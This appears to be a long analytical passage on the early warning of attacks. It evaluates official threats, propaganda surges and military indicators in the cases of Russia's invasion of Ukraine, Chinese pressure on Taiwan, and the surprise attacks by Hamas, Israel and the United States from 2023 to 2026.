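American and British intelligence agencies correctly predicted the invasion. They had satellite images of the troops, but commercial firms sold similar images, and Russians were posting videos of military trains on TikTok. The agencies also had secret evidence about what the troops were for. Officials have since said that this included intercepted communications and human sources. In early December 2021, the Washington Post reported, citing American intelligence, that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops.

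The agencies also had evidence that Putin doubted the West would react forcefully. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* recounts that the heads of the CIA and of American national intelligence later said they had learned this from secret reports and conversations with him. The forecasts based on cost lacked this information. It came from access to the Russian leadership, and counting Russian posts could not have revealed it. The agencies were much less accurate about the course of the war, and some American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

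The two governments then published an unusual amount of what they knew. Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom it believed Moscow might install in Kyiv. The United States disclosed a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. On 11 February it told allies that Russia might invade as early as the 16th. No invasion came that day, and the warning looked wrong until Russia invaded on the 24th.

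Publication did not stop the invasion, and many people did not believe what was published. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign policy chief: "We did not believe that the war was coming." Ukraine's defence minister said three days before the invasion that an attack was not imminent. The Kremlin encouraged such doubts. DFRLab reports that when Washington disclosed the planned video, the Kremlin replied that similar things had been said before and "nothing came of it".

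The disclosures probably did more to undermine Russia's pretext. By the time separatist officials accused Ukraine of shelling the kindergarten, foreign audiences had already heard that Russia might invent an attack. NATO StratCom COE found that Russian claims about NATO did not catch on outside pro-Kremlin circles and that people found them easier to mock than to believe. Twitter was also limiting the reach of pro-Kremlin accounts, so it is impossible to say how much the disclosures contributed. The warnings also gave allied governments time to prepare sanctions and send weapons, even where officials remained sceptical.

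Publishing intelligence makes narrative monitoring harder because both sides talk about invasion more. *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball?*, a review of think-tank forecasts, found markers of the invasion in American and British media during the previous year. Those media were reporting the official warnings, so an algorithm that detected the markers may only have picked up what intelligence agencies had told journalists.

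### Predictions of an attack on NATO

Some analysts now see similar preparation for a war with NATO. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russia had entered "Phase Zero", in which it was creating the informational and psychological conditions for a possible war with the alliance. The institute cited sabotage and drone flights over Europe as well as messaging. In 2021 it had wrongly forecast that Putin was "very unlikely" to attack Ukraine. It based that forecast on the downsides of an invasion, so the error is weak evidence of how well it interprets propaganda.

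NATO StratCom COE's bot counts were a poor test for Ukraine, but they are useful here because they concern Poland and the Baltic states, which Russia did not attack. Russian accounts have presented NATO expansion as a threat for as long as the centre has been counting. Before the exercises of September 2021, bots wrote about 60 per cent of Russian-language tweets on NATO and Latvia, and some spread a false story that Russian troops had already clashed with NATO forces there. In November, three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, migrants were crossing from Belarus into Poland and Lithuania, and fake accounts described the border as increasingly "reminiscent of preparations for war".

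Hostile messages about the Baltic states are therefore too common to be a warning on their own. A more informative sign would be a specific, previously rare claim, such as repeated official allegations that Estonia was about to attack its Russian-speaking minority, particularly if troops and supplies were moving at the same time. The predictions remain untested. "Phase Zero" gives no date for an attack, so a year without one cannot refute it, and an attack many years from now could still appear to confirm it.

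## Chinese official threats and military pressure on Taiwan

Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian leaders' public statements were easier to follow than the covert accounts. China has publicly threatened its opponents since 1949, and its record is the best argument for treating a government's words as a warning. The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since that year, when it won the civil war on the mainland and the defeated Nationalists moved their government to the island. Taiwan is now a democracy with its own armed forces, about 100 miles from the mainland, and Beijing has never ruled out taking it by force.

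### A ladder of warnings

Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, found a consistent pattern in how Beijing threatened force in crises over six decades. The warnings come as diplomatic protests, articles in authoritative newspapers and statements by leaders. If the opponent does not change course, more senior sources repeat them in plainer language, which may progress from hinting at force to threatening it outright. Beijing often moves troops at the same time and usually lets them be seen.

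China's official threats are meant to deter the opponent and, if that fails, to justify an attack. They therefore carry a recognisable message: China faces a serious threat, would prefer not to fight, and will fight if the other side mistakes its restraint for weakness. The speaker's rank matters as much as the wording. Software that groups texts by meaning could put a spokesman's complaint and a leading editorial into the same story and miss the escalation.

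The best-known escalation of official Chinese warnings ended with China's attack on Vietnam in February 1979. During 1978 the two communist governments quarrelled over their border, Vietnam's ethnic Chinese minority and Vietnam's alliance with the Soviet Union. Beijing began with spokesmen's complaints and diplomatic notes. In mid-December its foreign ministry warned that there was a limit to China's forbearance. On 25 December, as Vietnam launched a full invasion of China's ally Cambodia, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, used the same warning as the title of an editorial. The editorial told Hanoi not to complain later that nobody had warned it. At the end of January Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, said during a visit to Washington that Vietnam needed to be taught a lesson. Chinese troops crossed the border on 17 February, in what Beijing called a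 counter-attack in self-defence.

An analyst who took the editorial seriously would have had 54 days' strategic warning. The editorial gave no date, and by January the troops gathering near the border were a warning in themselves. But it helped to explain the troops' purpose, which most observers of the Russian build-up in 2021 could not tell.

### Threats that stopped short of war

China has also escalated its official threats and then eased them. The table lists the main crises in which Godwin and Miller found this kind of signalling.

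| Crisis | What Beijing objected to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | American forces crossing the 38th parallel into North Korea | War |
| India, 1961–62 | Indian military pressure along the disputed border | War |
| Vietnam, 1965–68 | The growing American war effort | No war between China and the United States |
| Soviet Union, 1968–69 | Soviet pressure along the border | Border fighting |
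| Vietnam, 1978–79 | Vietnam's border policy and invasion of Cambodia | War |
| Taiwan, 1991 | Debates in Taipei about the limits of its sovereignty claims | No force |
| Taiwan, 1995–96 | Taiwanese president's visit to the United States | Missile tests and exercises, no attack |
| Taiwan, 1999 | Taiwanese president's claim of "special state-to-state" relations | No attack |
| Taiwan, 2003–04 | Taiwanese plans for referendums | No attack |

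China went on to fight in four of the nine crises. That rate overstates how often Chinese warnings precede war, because Godwin and Miller studied major crises, and most Chinese warnings never become part of one. From 1958, for example, Beijing issued numbered "serious warnings" when American ships and aircraft entered waters and airspace it claimed. It issued hundreds of them without a war.

None of the four Taiwan crises led to an attack on the island. Godwin and Miller list all four among the cases in which Beijing signalled most systematically, so even its fullest set of threats over Taiwan has not yet preceded an invasion. One explanation is that the threats worked. Chinese warnings are usually conditional and tell the opponent to stop doing something. If Taiwan's leaders give up a plan because of a threat, the threat looks empty afterwards. Israel's alert of spring 1973 is hard to judge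 for the same reason. Anyone monitoring Chinese statements therefore also has to follow whether Taipei or Washington is about to do what Beijing has warned against.

Godwin and Miller thought that China, even with stronger forces, was "almost certain" to keep signalling before it attacked, since threats cost less than war and make a later war easier to justify. Easton (2025) notes in *Foggy With a Chance of Surprise Attack* that Chinese military textbooks urge officers at every level to use deception, and still teach the surprise attack of January 1955 on the Yijiangshan islands, which Taipei then held. Easton thinks an invasion of Taiwan with no warning at all remains virtually impossible, but that China does not need to eliminate all warning. The two views are compatible, because China could threaten Taiwan for months and still surprise it with the day, place and method of an attack.

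### RAND's six questions

China now has many more voices than it had in 1979, and some of them threaten war without the government's authority. In May 2021 Hu Xijin, the editor of the Global Times, a combative state-run newspaper, wrote on Twitter that Chinese missiles would probably hit bases in Australia if Australian troops fought for Taiwan. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) used this threat to demonstrate a method for deciding which statements to take seriously. It asks analysts to consider the strategic context, the content of the threat, its intended audience, the authority of the speaker and how widely other Chinese outlets repeat it. For policymakers it reduces these to six questions:

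1. Has the foreign ministry, the defence ministry or a higher body criticised the other side and warned it against going further?
2. Have trusted intermediaries, such as former officials, passed on the same message?
3. Has China applied several rounds of non-military pressure, such as trade restrictions?
4. Has it moved forces closer to the area?
5. Has it held exercises nearby, especially ones that combine several branches of its forces?
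6. Has it tested weapons or other capabilities that its war plan would need?

Hu's threat did badly on these questions. He had written it in English, Chinese-language state media had not spread it widely, and a defence ministry spokesman who criticised Australia on 27 May had not threatened force. The only partial "yes" was for economic pressure, which concerned other disputes. A surge detector could easily have rated the threat as serious, because foreign newspapers reported the tweet around the world.

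The questions work less well for Taiwan. Official warnings, trade restrictions and joint exercises near the island are now so common that at least three of the answers would be "yes" in an ordinary year. RAND does not say how many "yes" answers should count as an alarm. For Taiwan, an analyst would need to ask whether each answer had changed, which requires a good record of what is normal. Only the first question can be answered from public statements alone, since intermediaries often speak in private. In October 1950, for example, Beijing warned Washington through India's ambassador that it would enter the Korean War, and American leaders discounted the message.

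### Counting threats in the People's Daily

*Forecasting the use of force* (Wong 2026, Cambridge University Press), a study of the People's Daily, provides the most systematic evidence that Chinese official statements come before Chinese action. Wong tests two theories that make opposite predictions. In the first, a public threat makes it harder for a leader to back down, because people at home will think less of a leader who does, so threats should precede action. In the second, vague threats are bluster. Experiments have found that some people in autocracies approve of tough language even if nothing follows, so a government can use it to satisfy them while avoiding a fight.

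Wong needed a list of phrases that threaten harm without naming an action or a time. Wong started with a sentence from an earlier survey experiment, in which a Chinese leader warned that Japan would be responsible for "the consequences". Wong then used Word2Vec, an older embedding model that compares single words, to find terms that the People's Daily used in similar ways to "the consequences", "all consequences" and "serious consequences". The search covered foreign affairs articles from a collection of more than two million articles published between 1949 and 2023.

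For each period of Chinese leadership from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping, Wong collected the 100 terms closest to each starting word. That left 1,160 different terms once Wong had removed duplicates. With the help of two research assistants, Wong reduced them to 19 phrases. "Respond with force" was too explicit to qualify, and "not tolerate" expressed an attitude without implying a consequence. Each article then received a score:

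threat score = (number of threat phrases / total number of words) × 100

A 1,000-word article with five of the phrases scores 0.5. Wong scored 1,111 political articles from 2016 to 2022 that had "Taiwan" in the headline, and the most threatening one scored 2.06.

The measure of military escalation came from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), a database that software compiles from news reports of what one state did to another. It rates hostile events from −1 to −10. Wong kept only those at −10, the "fight" category, with China as the actor and Taiwan as the target. Each of the 2,557 days in the period counted as 1 if the database held such an event and 0 if it did not. The simplest version of the model was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of an escalation on a given day:

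log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (the previous day's average threat score) + an adjustment for the year

A one-point increase in the threat score was associated with 2.7 times the odds of escalation the next day. The result held when Wong controlled for the scores of the previous four days and for whether an escalation had occurred the day before. It also held with three-day and five-day averages and with several other statistical methods. Wong concluded that the rhetoric is a credible indicator of China's short-term intentions and that the bluster theory does not fit these data.

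A one-point rise is very large on a scale that ends at 2.06, equivalent to ten more threat phrases in a 1,000-word article. One extra phrase would raise the score by 0.1 and the odds of escalation by only about 10 per cent. Even after a one-point rise, escalation may remain unlikely. For example, if escalations happened on 2 per cent of days (an invented figure), the chance of one on the day after such a rise would be about 5 per cent, so about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false.

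### What the one-day lead is worth

China and Taiwan fought no battles between 2016 and 2022, so the "fight" events cannot be attacks in the usual sense. Most probably come from reports of exercises and of aircraft or ships near the island, and some may be software errors. Wong left out events that the database classed as verbal threats, but acknowledges that a system built on news reports can confuse words with actions. News reports also run late, so the database may date some escalations to the day after they began, which could account for part of the one-day lead.

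A more serious concern is that the rhetoric may not predict the action, because both may be responses to the same event. When Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022, Beijing condemned the visit at once and began large exercises around the island on 4 August. Because a newspaper can publish an article overnight, while ships and aircraft take longer to organise, the statements would come first even if an analyst could learn nothing more from them than from the visit itself. Wong adjusted for the year and for recent escalation, but not for visits, speeches, elections or arms sales.

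Later exercises followed the same pattern. RANE's *Taiwan report highlights evolving security orientation* (2025) describes the drills of May 2024, October 2024 and April 2025 as responses to speeches by Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. The drills began 3, 4 and 19 days after the speeches, respectively. Treating each of Lai's major speeches as a warning would have given more notice of these exercises than the People's Daily model's one day, but it would also have produced false alarms, because exercises don't follow all his speeches.

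Threats can still be a useful indicator when the same visit prompts both the threats and the military exercises. If Beijing responds to some visits with both and to others with neither, the threats could help an analyst predict whether exercises will follow. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar visits and check whether harsher articles went with harsher military responses. They could also measure how much adding the threat score to a calendar of political events improves a forecast.

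Wong's article reports how well the model fits the data from 2016 to 2022 and describes no test on days held back from it. A model often fits the data used to build it better than it predicts new cases. The phrases also came from articles published as late as 2023, which an analyst in 2016 could not have read. A fairer test would build the phrase list and the model only from material available by the end of one year, then use them to predict the next. China has held several large exercises since 2022, so the data for such a test already exist.

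Wong gave a score of zero to days on which the People's Daily published nothing about Taiwan. With 1,111 articles over 2,557 days, at least 1,446 days, or 57 per cent, had no articles. This scoring adds another uncertainty because the model treats a calm day the same as one on which Beijing is keeping quiet to protect a plan.

The study also provides little evidence about an invasion, because none took place in the period. Threats could precede a war as they do exercises, since the People's Daily did threaten Vietnam before China attacked in 1979. But Beijing wants people to notice an exercise meant to frighten Taiwan, whereas it would have strong reasons to hide the date of a landing, so the model is best understood as a short-range forecast of coercion.

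Wong chose the People's Daily because it speaks for the party's Central Committee and other outlets must follow its line. Wong suggests that lower-ranking outlets may bluster more because they do not put the leadership's reputation at risk. This agrees with RAND's reading of Hu Xijin and is a good reason to count official and state channels separately.

### Covert campaigns around the exercises

The evidence for covert accounts is much weaker. Theiss expects that in a future crisis over Taiwan the earliest signs will be changes in Chinese stories rather than visible military movements. But these stories come from China-aligned media and official messages, so even a clear rise in them would be little evidence of activity by covert accounts. The rise in coordination before five of six exercises could also be due to chance. If coordination were equally likely to rise or fall before each exercise,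 it would rise before at least five of the six about 11 per cent of the time. General growth in coverage of Taiwan would make such a result even more likely.

A useful study would measure the same accounts before, during and after each exercise, and over many quiet weeks chosen in advance. If the posts increased only after the ships had sailed, they would be part of the exercise and give no warning. If they increased after a speech by Taiwan's president but before the ships sailed, the speech could have caused both the posts and the exercise, the same problem as with the People's Daily. The study would also need to cover different kinds of exercises, because Beijing has less messaging to prepare for an operation it announces on the morning it begins than for one it has advertised.

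Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, counted 2.16 million pieces of false or biased Chinese content in 2024, or about 5,900 a day, up from 1.33 million in 2023, or about 3,600 a day. These totals don't show whether China published more or the bureau became better at finding it. Either way, a campaign large enough to stand out in 2023 might not have stood out in 2024.

Language models probably help increase the number of propaganda posts aimed at Taiwan. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a system that uses AI to write and spread tailored propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running a network of bots. When every post needed a human writer, a sudden increase suggested that somebody had decided to spend money on it. A model can produce ten times as many posts at little extra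 cost, so volume is now a weaker sign of a government's interest. An operator can also keep output high all year, which would leave no surge to detect before an attack.

Chinese planners may also want the heaviest psychological pressure to coincide with the attack. In *Total War on Taipei*, Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026) examine a concept for quickly capturing and subduing Taiwan's capital, which Chinese military researchers published in March 2025. They interpret the concept as an attempt to give psychological effects a larger role in China's war planning. It is a proposal by researchers and may not reflect an operational plan. But if commanders adopted it, monitoring might detect the largest surge in influence operations after the attack had begun.

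### How constant pressure hides a change

The same problem affects ships and aircraft. CSIS's *The Geometry of Coercion* found that, between January 2020 and December 2025, the daily average number of Chinese coast guard vessels entering waters near Taiwan rose by more than 500 per cent, equivalent to steady growth of about 35 per cent a year. Daily incursions into the second of Taiwan's maritime security rings more than quadrupled. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026) reports that Taipei's annual review in August 2026 described a further tightening.

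A rising baseline makes a new increase harder to detect in two ways. The higher average makes a given number of ships look less unusual, and the wider variation makes an increase look like normal fluctuation. Suppose that an average of 2 ships a day used to appear, with a standard deviation of 1. Six extra ships would then have produced a surge score of 6, which would have been obvious. If the average is now 12 and the standard deviation 4, six extra ships bring the total to 18 but produce a score of only 1.5, which would occur often by chance.

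The larger routine force also needs less reinforcement before it can attack. According to RANE, Taiwan's 2025 defence report warned that China wants to make its military presence seem normal, dull Western reactions and give itself a permanent pretext for rapid escalation. In September 2026 Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, warned that Chinese drills could turn into real combat at any time (三立新聞網, *中共恐隨時「由演轉戰」！吳釗燮揭最大隱憂在台灣內部*, 2026). Egypt used its regular exercises in the same way before October 1973. Taiwan's government has an interest in stressing the danger because it wants support for higher defence spending, but Chinese activity has indeed grown.

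Analysts can partly avoid this problem by comparing Chinese forces with what an attack would need, rather than with last month's numbers. A landing on Taiwan would require far more transport ships, fuel, ammunition and medical support than a routine patrol. Those needs stay roughly the same even if military activity in the strait increases. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the former CIA analyst John Culver argued that if Beijing planned a war, there ought to be reliable indications of it. He was responding to a wave of predictions, including one that China could attack as early as 2024. China did not attack that year, but that does not disprove the claim that it could have.

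An invasion of Taiwan requires a minimum number of ships, but China could attack without first publishing any unusual propaganda. Narrative monitoring can only compare current propaganda with past propaganda, so a rising baseline is a bigger problem for it than for counting landing ships.

Smaller operations are harder to recognise by either method. ASPI's *The Taiwan scenarios 2* describes war games in which China tried subversion, a quarantine, a blockade and a full invasion. It warns that in all four, the early signs of serious escalation may look like routine coercion. The signs it describes include subtle shifts in political messaging as well as changes in military deployments and cyber activity.

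### The indicator list of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security, an American research group formerly called the Project 2049 Institute, published a study that ranks propaganda alongside other signs of a coming attack. Ann Kowalewski, Randall Schriver and two other analysts reviewed China's past decisions to use force and drew up six primary and nine secondary indicators. Schriver, the institute's founder, is a former US assistant secretary of defence. The institute's stated mission is to help the United States win its competition with China, so it is not neutral, but this gives it no obvious reason to rank propaganda high or low.

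The Taiwanese news report *美智庫列攻台預警 糧食與後勤也入列* (Huang, 2026) lists all six primary indicators and three of the secondary ones. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether a system that follows public messages could detect each of them.

| Indicator | Rank | Visible in public messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger food stockpiles and better food transport | Primary | Partly, through official plans and trade notices |
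| "Red lines" that Beijing conveys to its opponent | Primary | Only if Beijing states them publicly |
| New military leaders | Primary | Usually, once Beijing announces them |
| Building of infrastructure with both civilian and military uses | Primary | Partly |
| Marked increase in military activity in disputed areas | Primary | Mostly through reports by other governments |
| Expansion of logistics and mobilisation of troops | Primary | Partly, if local notices or videos appear |
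| Mass propaganda mobilisation | Secondary | Yes |
| Explicit spoken or written warnings | Secondary | Yes, unless Beijing delivers them privately |
| Suspension of diplomatic programmes | Secondary | Usually |

The secondary indicators are meant to be read together with other evidence. Huang does not report why the indicators are ranked in this order, but China's record suggests possible reasons. Beijing has mobilised its propaganda in crises over Taiwan that ended without an attack, and it can do so quickly and cheaply. Food reserves and transport take time and money to build, and they are less useful to a government that does not expect a long conflict or sanctions. They are still ambiguous signs, because a country that imports much of its food has peaceful reasons to store more.

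The ranking of red lines above explicit warnings is more surprising, since both are statements. A red line specifies the act that would lead China to use force, so an analyst can watch for that act. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, drew one in 1950 when he told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. A warning of grave consequences may be more frightening without specifying what would trigger them. The People's Daily study measured vague threats like this, which is another reason not to expect too much from it.

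The institute's central argument is that the United States' warning advantage is shrinking. The notice for the study's launch, Institute for Indo-Pacific Security's *Indications and Warning for a Taiwan Contingency* (2026), advertised a discussion of how China has eroded that advantage. According to Huang, the authors think that as China steadily raises the pressure, routine coercion looks more and more like preparation for war. They do not claim that all the signs on their list have appeared.

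The study also distinguishes three kinds of attack: missile and air strikes, a blockade or quarantine, and a full amphibious invasion. Signs of coming strikes would include mass production of rockets and drones, extra ammunition sent to the military commands nearest Taiwan, and a higher alert level for China's missile force. None of these signs depends on public messages, and propaganda would provide warning of the strikes only if Beijing chose to threaten them.

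Official statements should be more useful before a quarantine. China could present one as ordinary law enforcement, with coast guard ships inspecting cargo bound for Taiwan. Shipping companies would need to know the rules to obey them, so Beijing would have to publish at least part of its plan. A new customs regulation might be a better warning than thousands of hostile posts, even if it appeared only once and in routine language.

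## Surprise attacks of 2023 to 2026 and deliberate deception

An attacker that relies on surprise has no reason to announce its plans, whereas China might have reason to announce a quarantine in advance. Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, surprised Israel in October 2023. Israel and then the United States surprised Iran in June 2025, and American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026. Each of these attackers sent messages through at least one channel beforehand, but the few published counts show that messages surged after the fighting began.

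### What Hamas showed in public

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas broke through the barrier around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli officers had believed that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting a large war, and Hamas encouraged this belief. *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* (Zitun) reports that the Israeli military's inquiry found that Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire while secretly preparing to overrun the division guarding the border. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) adds that in May 2023 Hamas gave Israel intelligence about Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group then exchanging fire with Israel. Hamas shared this intelligence privately, so a monitor of public messages would have missed it.

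Some of the calm was unintended. Zitun reports that the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the attack plan by two years, which made Israel more complacent. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes a summary of the military's findings, in which the military says that Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics" but adds that it made this judgement in hindsight. The military also has a reason to credit Hamas with skill, because it has to explain its own failure.

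Hamas trained openly. Los Angeles Times' *Hamas practiced in plain sight, posting video of mock attack* (2023) describes a two-minute video Hamas posted on 12 September, in which fighters blew up a replica of the border gate and moved through a mock Israeli town, firing at paper targets. BBC's *How Hamas built a force to attack Israel on 7 October* used videos from public channels to trace four joint drills over three years and identify ten other armed groups that took part. The fighters also practised taking hostages. The first drill was in December 2020 and the last was 25 days before the attack, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

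*Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) reports that senior officers in Israeli military intelligence dismissed such training as a way to maintain the fighters' skills and morale. That was a reasonable interpretation of the first three joint drills, since no invasion had followed them. An analyst who raised an alarm at every drill would have been wrong three times before correctly warning of the attack 25 days ahead.

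The best evidence that Hamas's public messages could have given a warning comes from Jonathan Dahoah-Halevi, a reserve lieutenant colonel whose analysis The Jerusalem Post summarised after the attack. He examined open Telegram channels affiliated with Hamas, including one run by a fighter in its elite Nukhba force. A message on 17 September told readers to expect "a major security event soon". Another the next day told Israelis living near Gaza to flee, and a third on 21 September announced that "the decision has been made". At 12.26 a.m. on 7 October, about six hours before the attack, a post on the fighter's channel read: "You have been warned. What is coming will be immense."

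These threats were more specific than ordinary hostility, and the earliest came nearly three weeks before the attack. But Dahoah-Halevi selected them when he already knew the date, and the newspaper's summary doesn't include a count of similar threats in earlier months. Hanauer and Connell report that only a few senior leaders knew the invasion plan, so the people behind these channels may just have been boasting in September. The midnight posts are harder to dismiss because fighters may have had their orders by then.

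### The surge that followed the attack

McCafferty and Yilmaz's *Hamas Telegram in the Immediate Wake of Their 7 October Terrorist Attack(s)* counts posts on the official Telegram channel of the al-Qassam Brigades, Hamas's armed wing, and on a channel belonging to supporters. The two channels carried 16 posts from 4 to 6 October and 703 from 7 to 9 October. The supporters' channel, which had posted nothing since 5 July, produced 629 of the later posts. The official channel rose from 16 posts to 74, and part of that rise may have come from cyberattacks that disrupted Hamas's websites and left Telegram as a main outlet.

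A three-day baseline cannot rule out an increase in September. McCafferty and Yilmaz also left out text-only posts, so their count would have missed purely written threats like those Dahoah-Halevi quotes.

Audiences did not grow beforehand either. DFRLab's *In Israel-Hamas conflict, social media become tools of propaganda and disinformation* (2023) reports that a channel called Gaza Now held steady at about 350,000 subscribers until the attack, then nearly doubled within 24 hours. The official channel of Hezbollah, Hamas's ally in Lebanon, shrank from almost 90,000 subscribers in July to fewer than 57,000 on 6 October. By contrast, Theisen and colleagues found that Russian military bloggers increased their posting before the invasion of Ukraine.

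At 7.14 a.m., the al-Qassam Brigades used Telegram to announce their attack, according to the Atlantic Council's *How social media platforms shaped our initial understanding of the Israel-Hamas conflict*. The first rockets had landed about 45 minutes earlier.

### What Israel had stopped watching

Israel had closed Hatzav, the military intelligence unit best placed to read these channels. Hatzav monitored social media in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, state media. Hanauer and Connell recount that the army lowered the rank of Hatzav's commander in 2016 and shut the unit in December 2021. Bohbot reports in *IDF revives disbanded Hatzav intelligence unit amid regional threats* that the army has since revived it.

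Secret collection had shrunk too. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort. In 2021 it also paused its collection on Gaza at night and at weekends, and the attack came early on a Saturday.

The Israeli inquiries give little reason to think that Hatzav alone would have prevented the surprise. In November 2025 a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman reported that Israel had not lacked information, and that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" (Lappin, 2025, *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*). Soldiers who watched the border cameras had reported near-daily drills. In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200 wrote that Hamas was training "with large forces, for a big event", and a senior intelligence officer replied that this sounded imaginary to him. Zitun writes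 that Israel had obtained Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and dismissed it as unrealistic. A report on Telegram threats would probably have gone to the same sceptical officers.

Writers who have studied the failure disagree about who was most to blame. Hanauer and Connell emphasise that leaders ignored their analysts, while Jones and Pinfold trace the problem to assumptions that the prime minister's office set. The military's own inquiry criticised the army for relying too much on early warning, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army report reveals years of misreading Hamas*. If more troops had been guarding the border, fewer people would have died when the warning was missed.

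### Talks with Iran and threats to Venezuela

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military commanders on 13 June 2025. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman two days later, and President Donald Trump had just said publicly that he did not want Israel to attack while a deal was possible. Many observers assumed Israel would not attack before the meeting. Accounts differ on whether Washington meant the talks as a ruse, but even sincere talks would have been misleading if Israel had already decided to attack.

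Deadlines both helped and misled observers. Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement, and Israel attacked on the 61st, so an analyst who took the deadline literally would have been on guard on the right day. On 19 June the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the war, but American bombers struck three nuclear sites less than three days later. The statement was literally true, because "within two weeks" could mean the next day, but it suggested there was time left.

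The American strike also used deception to keep Iran from learning where and when the B-2 bombers would attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025). General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said afterwards that some bombers had flown west over the Pacific as decoys while the strike force flew east. Amateur flight trackers noticed the westbound group, and news outlets reported it.

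A narrative monitor would have found few useful signs of the attack. Israeli leaders had threatened to strike Iran for more than a decade, so another threat would not have stood out. In the Telegram collection described earlier, messages about Gaza and Iran peaked on the first day of the war. The United States began withdrawing some embassy staff from Iraq on 11 June, which was a better sign, although governments also take such precautions when no attack follows.

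The raid on Venezuela followed months of public threats from American officials. American warships gathered in the Caribbean, and from September 2025 the United States attacked boats that it accused of carrying drugs. Trump said repeatedly that strikes on land would come soon, and in November he declared Venezuela's airspace closed. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of the country. Venezuela's government had strategic warning, but the threats could also have been meant to frighten Maduro into leaving, and they gave no indication of when or how the raid would happen.

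Alethea, a firm that sells narrative monitoring, found a coordinated campaign after the raid. State-aligned media and a wider network of websites urged countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia to stop buying American weapons. The people behind the campaign were exploiting someone else's attack, so even finding it earlier would not have revealed American plans.

| Attack | Public messages beforehand | Measured change |
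|---|---|---|
| Hamas on Israel, October 2023 | Calls for a ceasefire, filmed drills, threats on affiliated channels | Few posts on two channels in the last three days, then a steep rise |
| Israel on Iran, June 2025 | Long-standing Israeli threats, American talks with Iran | Telegram messages about Gaza and Iran peaked on the first day of the war |
| United States on Iran, June 2025 | Statement that Trump would decide within two weeks | No separate count |
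| United States in Venezuela, January 2026 | Months of official threats | Campaign by state-aligned media afterwards, no earlier count |

### Why the worst surprises may look quiet

A government must make its threats heard to coerce an opponent, but if it has decided to attack by surprise, it gains nothing from extra threats and may lose a great deal. For this reason, George expected some leaders to forgo preparatory propaganda. A narrative monitor is therefore likely to detect coercive campaigns more often than surprise attacks, even though defenders need warning most before a surprise attack, because they are least likely to have prepared for it.

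An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose that 60 of 100 attacks follow a long public campaign of threats, and the other 40 are planned surprises. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second would detect 48 + 8 = 56 of the 100 attacks, a respectable rate for such a difficult task. But it would miss 32 of the 40 surprises, and in many of the 48 attacks it flagged in the first group, the defender would already have heard the threats on the news.

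Software that learns from past cases may make the imbalance worse. Researchers have the most data on long, public crises, such as Russia's build-up around Ukraine and China's exercises near Taiwan. A model trained on them would learn the signs of a public crisis and could treat a month without those signs as safe.

The division between loud coercion and quiet surprise has exceptions. The United States threatened Venezuela for months and still surprised Maduro, because the threats had become familiar and gave no date. Hamas fighters boasted while their leaders feigned restraint. An attacker's ability to stay quiet also depends on the kind of attack. A government can send a few dozen aircraft to strike without preparing its public for hardship, but one that must call up hundreds of thousands of reservists will find it hard to avoid explaining why. Narrative monitoring is therefore likely to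 be weakest against raids and sudden opening strikes.

### Silence as an indicator

If quiet helps an attacker, a sudden silence might be a warning. DarkOwl's *Hamas Affiliated Channels Quiet Preceding Invasion?* (2023) tested this on Telegram channels that the company, a data vendor, was already tracking. Seven of the eleven channels it discusses in most detail stopped posting for a period before the 7 October attack. One belonged to Abu Ubaidah, the al-Qassam Brigades' spokesman. It had almost 400,000 followers and posted nothing between 6 July and 7 October.

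The dates do not suggest a common order to go silent. One hacking group's channel stopped on 2 April, two Hamas-linked channels stopped in early July, and others stopped at various times until 22 September. If an analyst had set an alert for any channel that was silent for 14 days, the first alert would have come in mid-April and the last on 6 October. Some channels posted irregularly anyway. The two that stopped in early July may have had no more news to post, because a large Israeli raid on the West Bank city of Jenin ended on 5 July.

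Other channels kept posting, including an English-language one that appeared to make official statements for Hamas. Its last post before the attack praised the October 1973 war as proof that resistance was the only way to deter Israel. The post appeared around the fiftieth anniversary of that war, when a Hamas channel would have mentioned it anyway, so it looks ominous only in hindsight. DarkOwl found no clear pattern and no sign of coordination.

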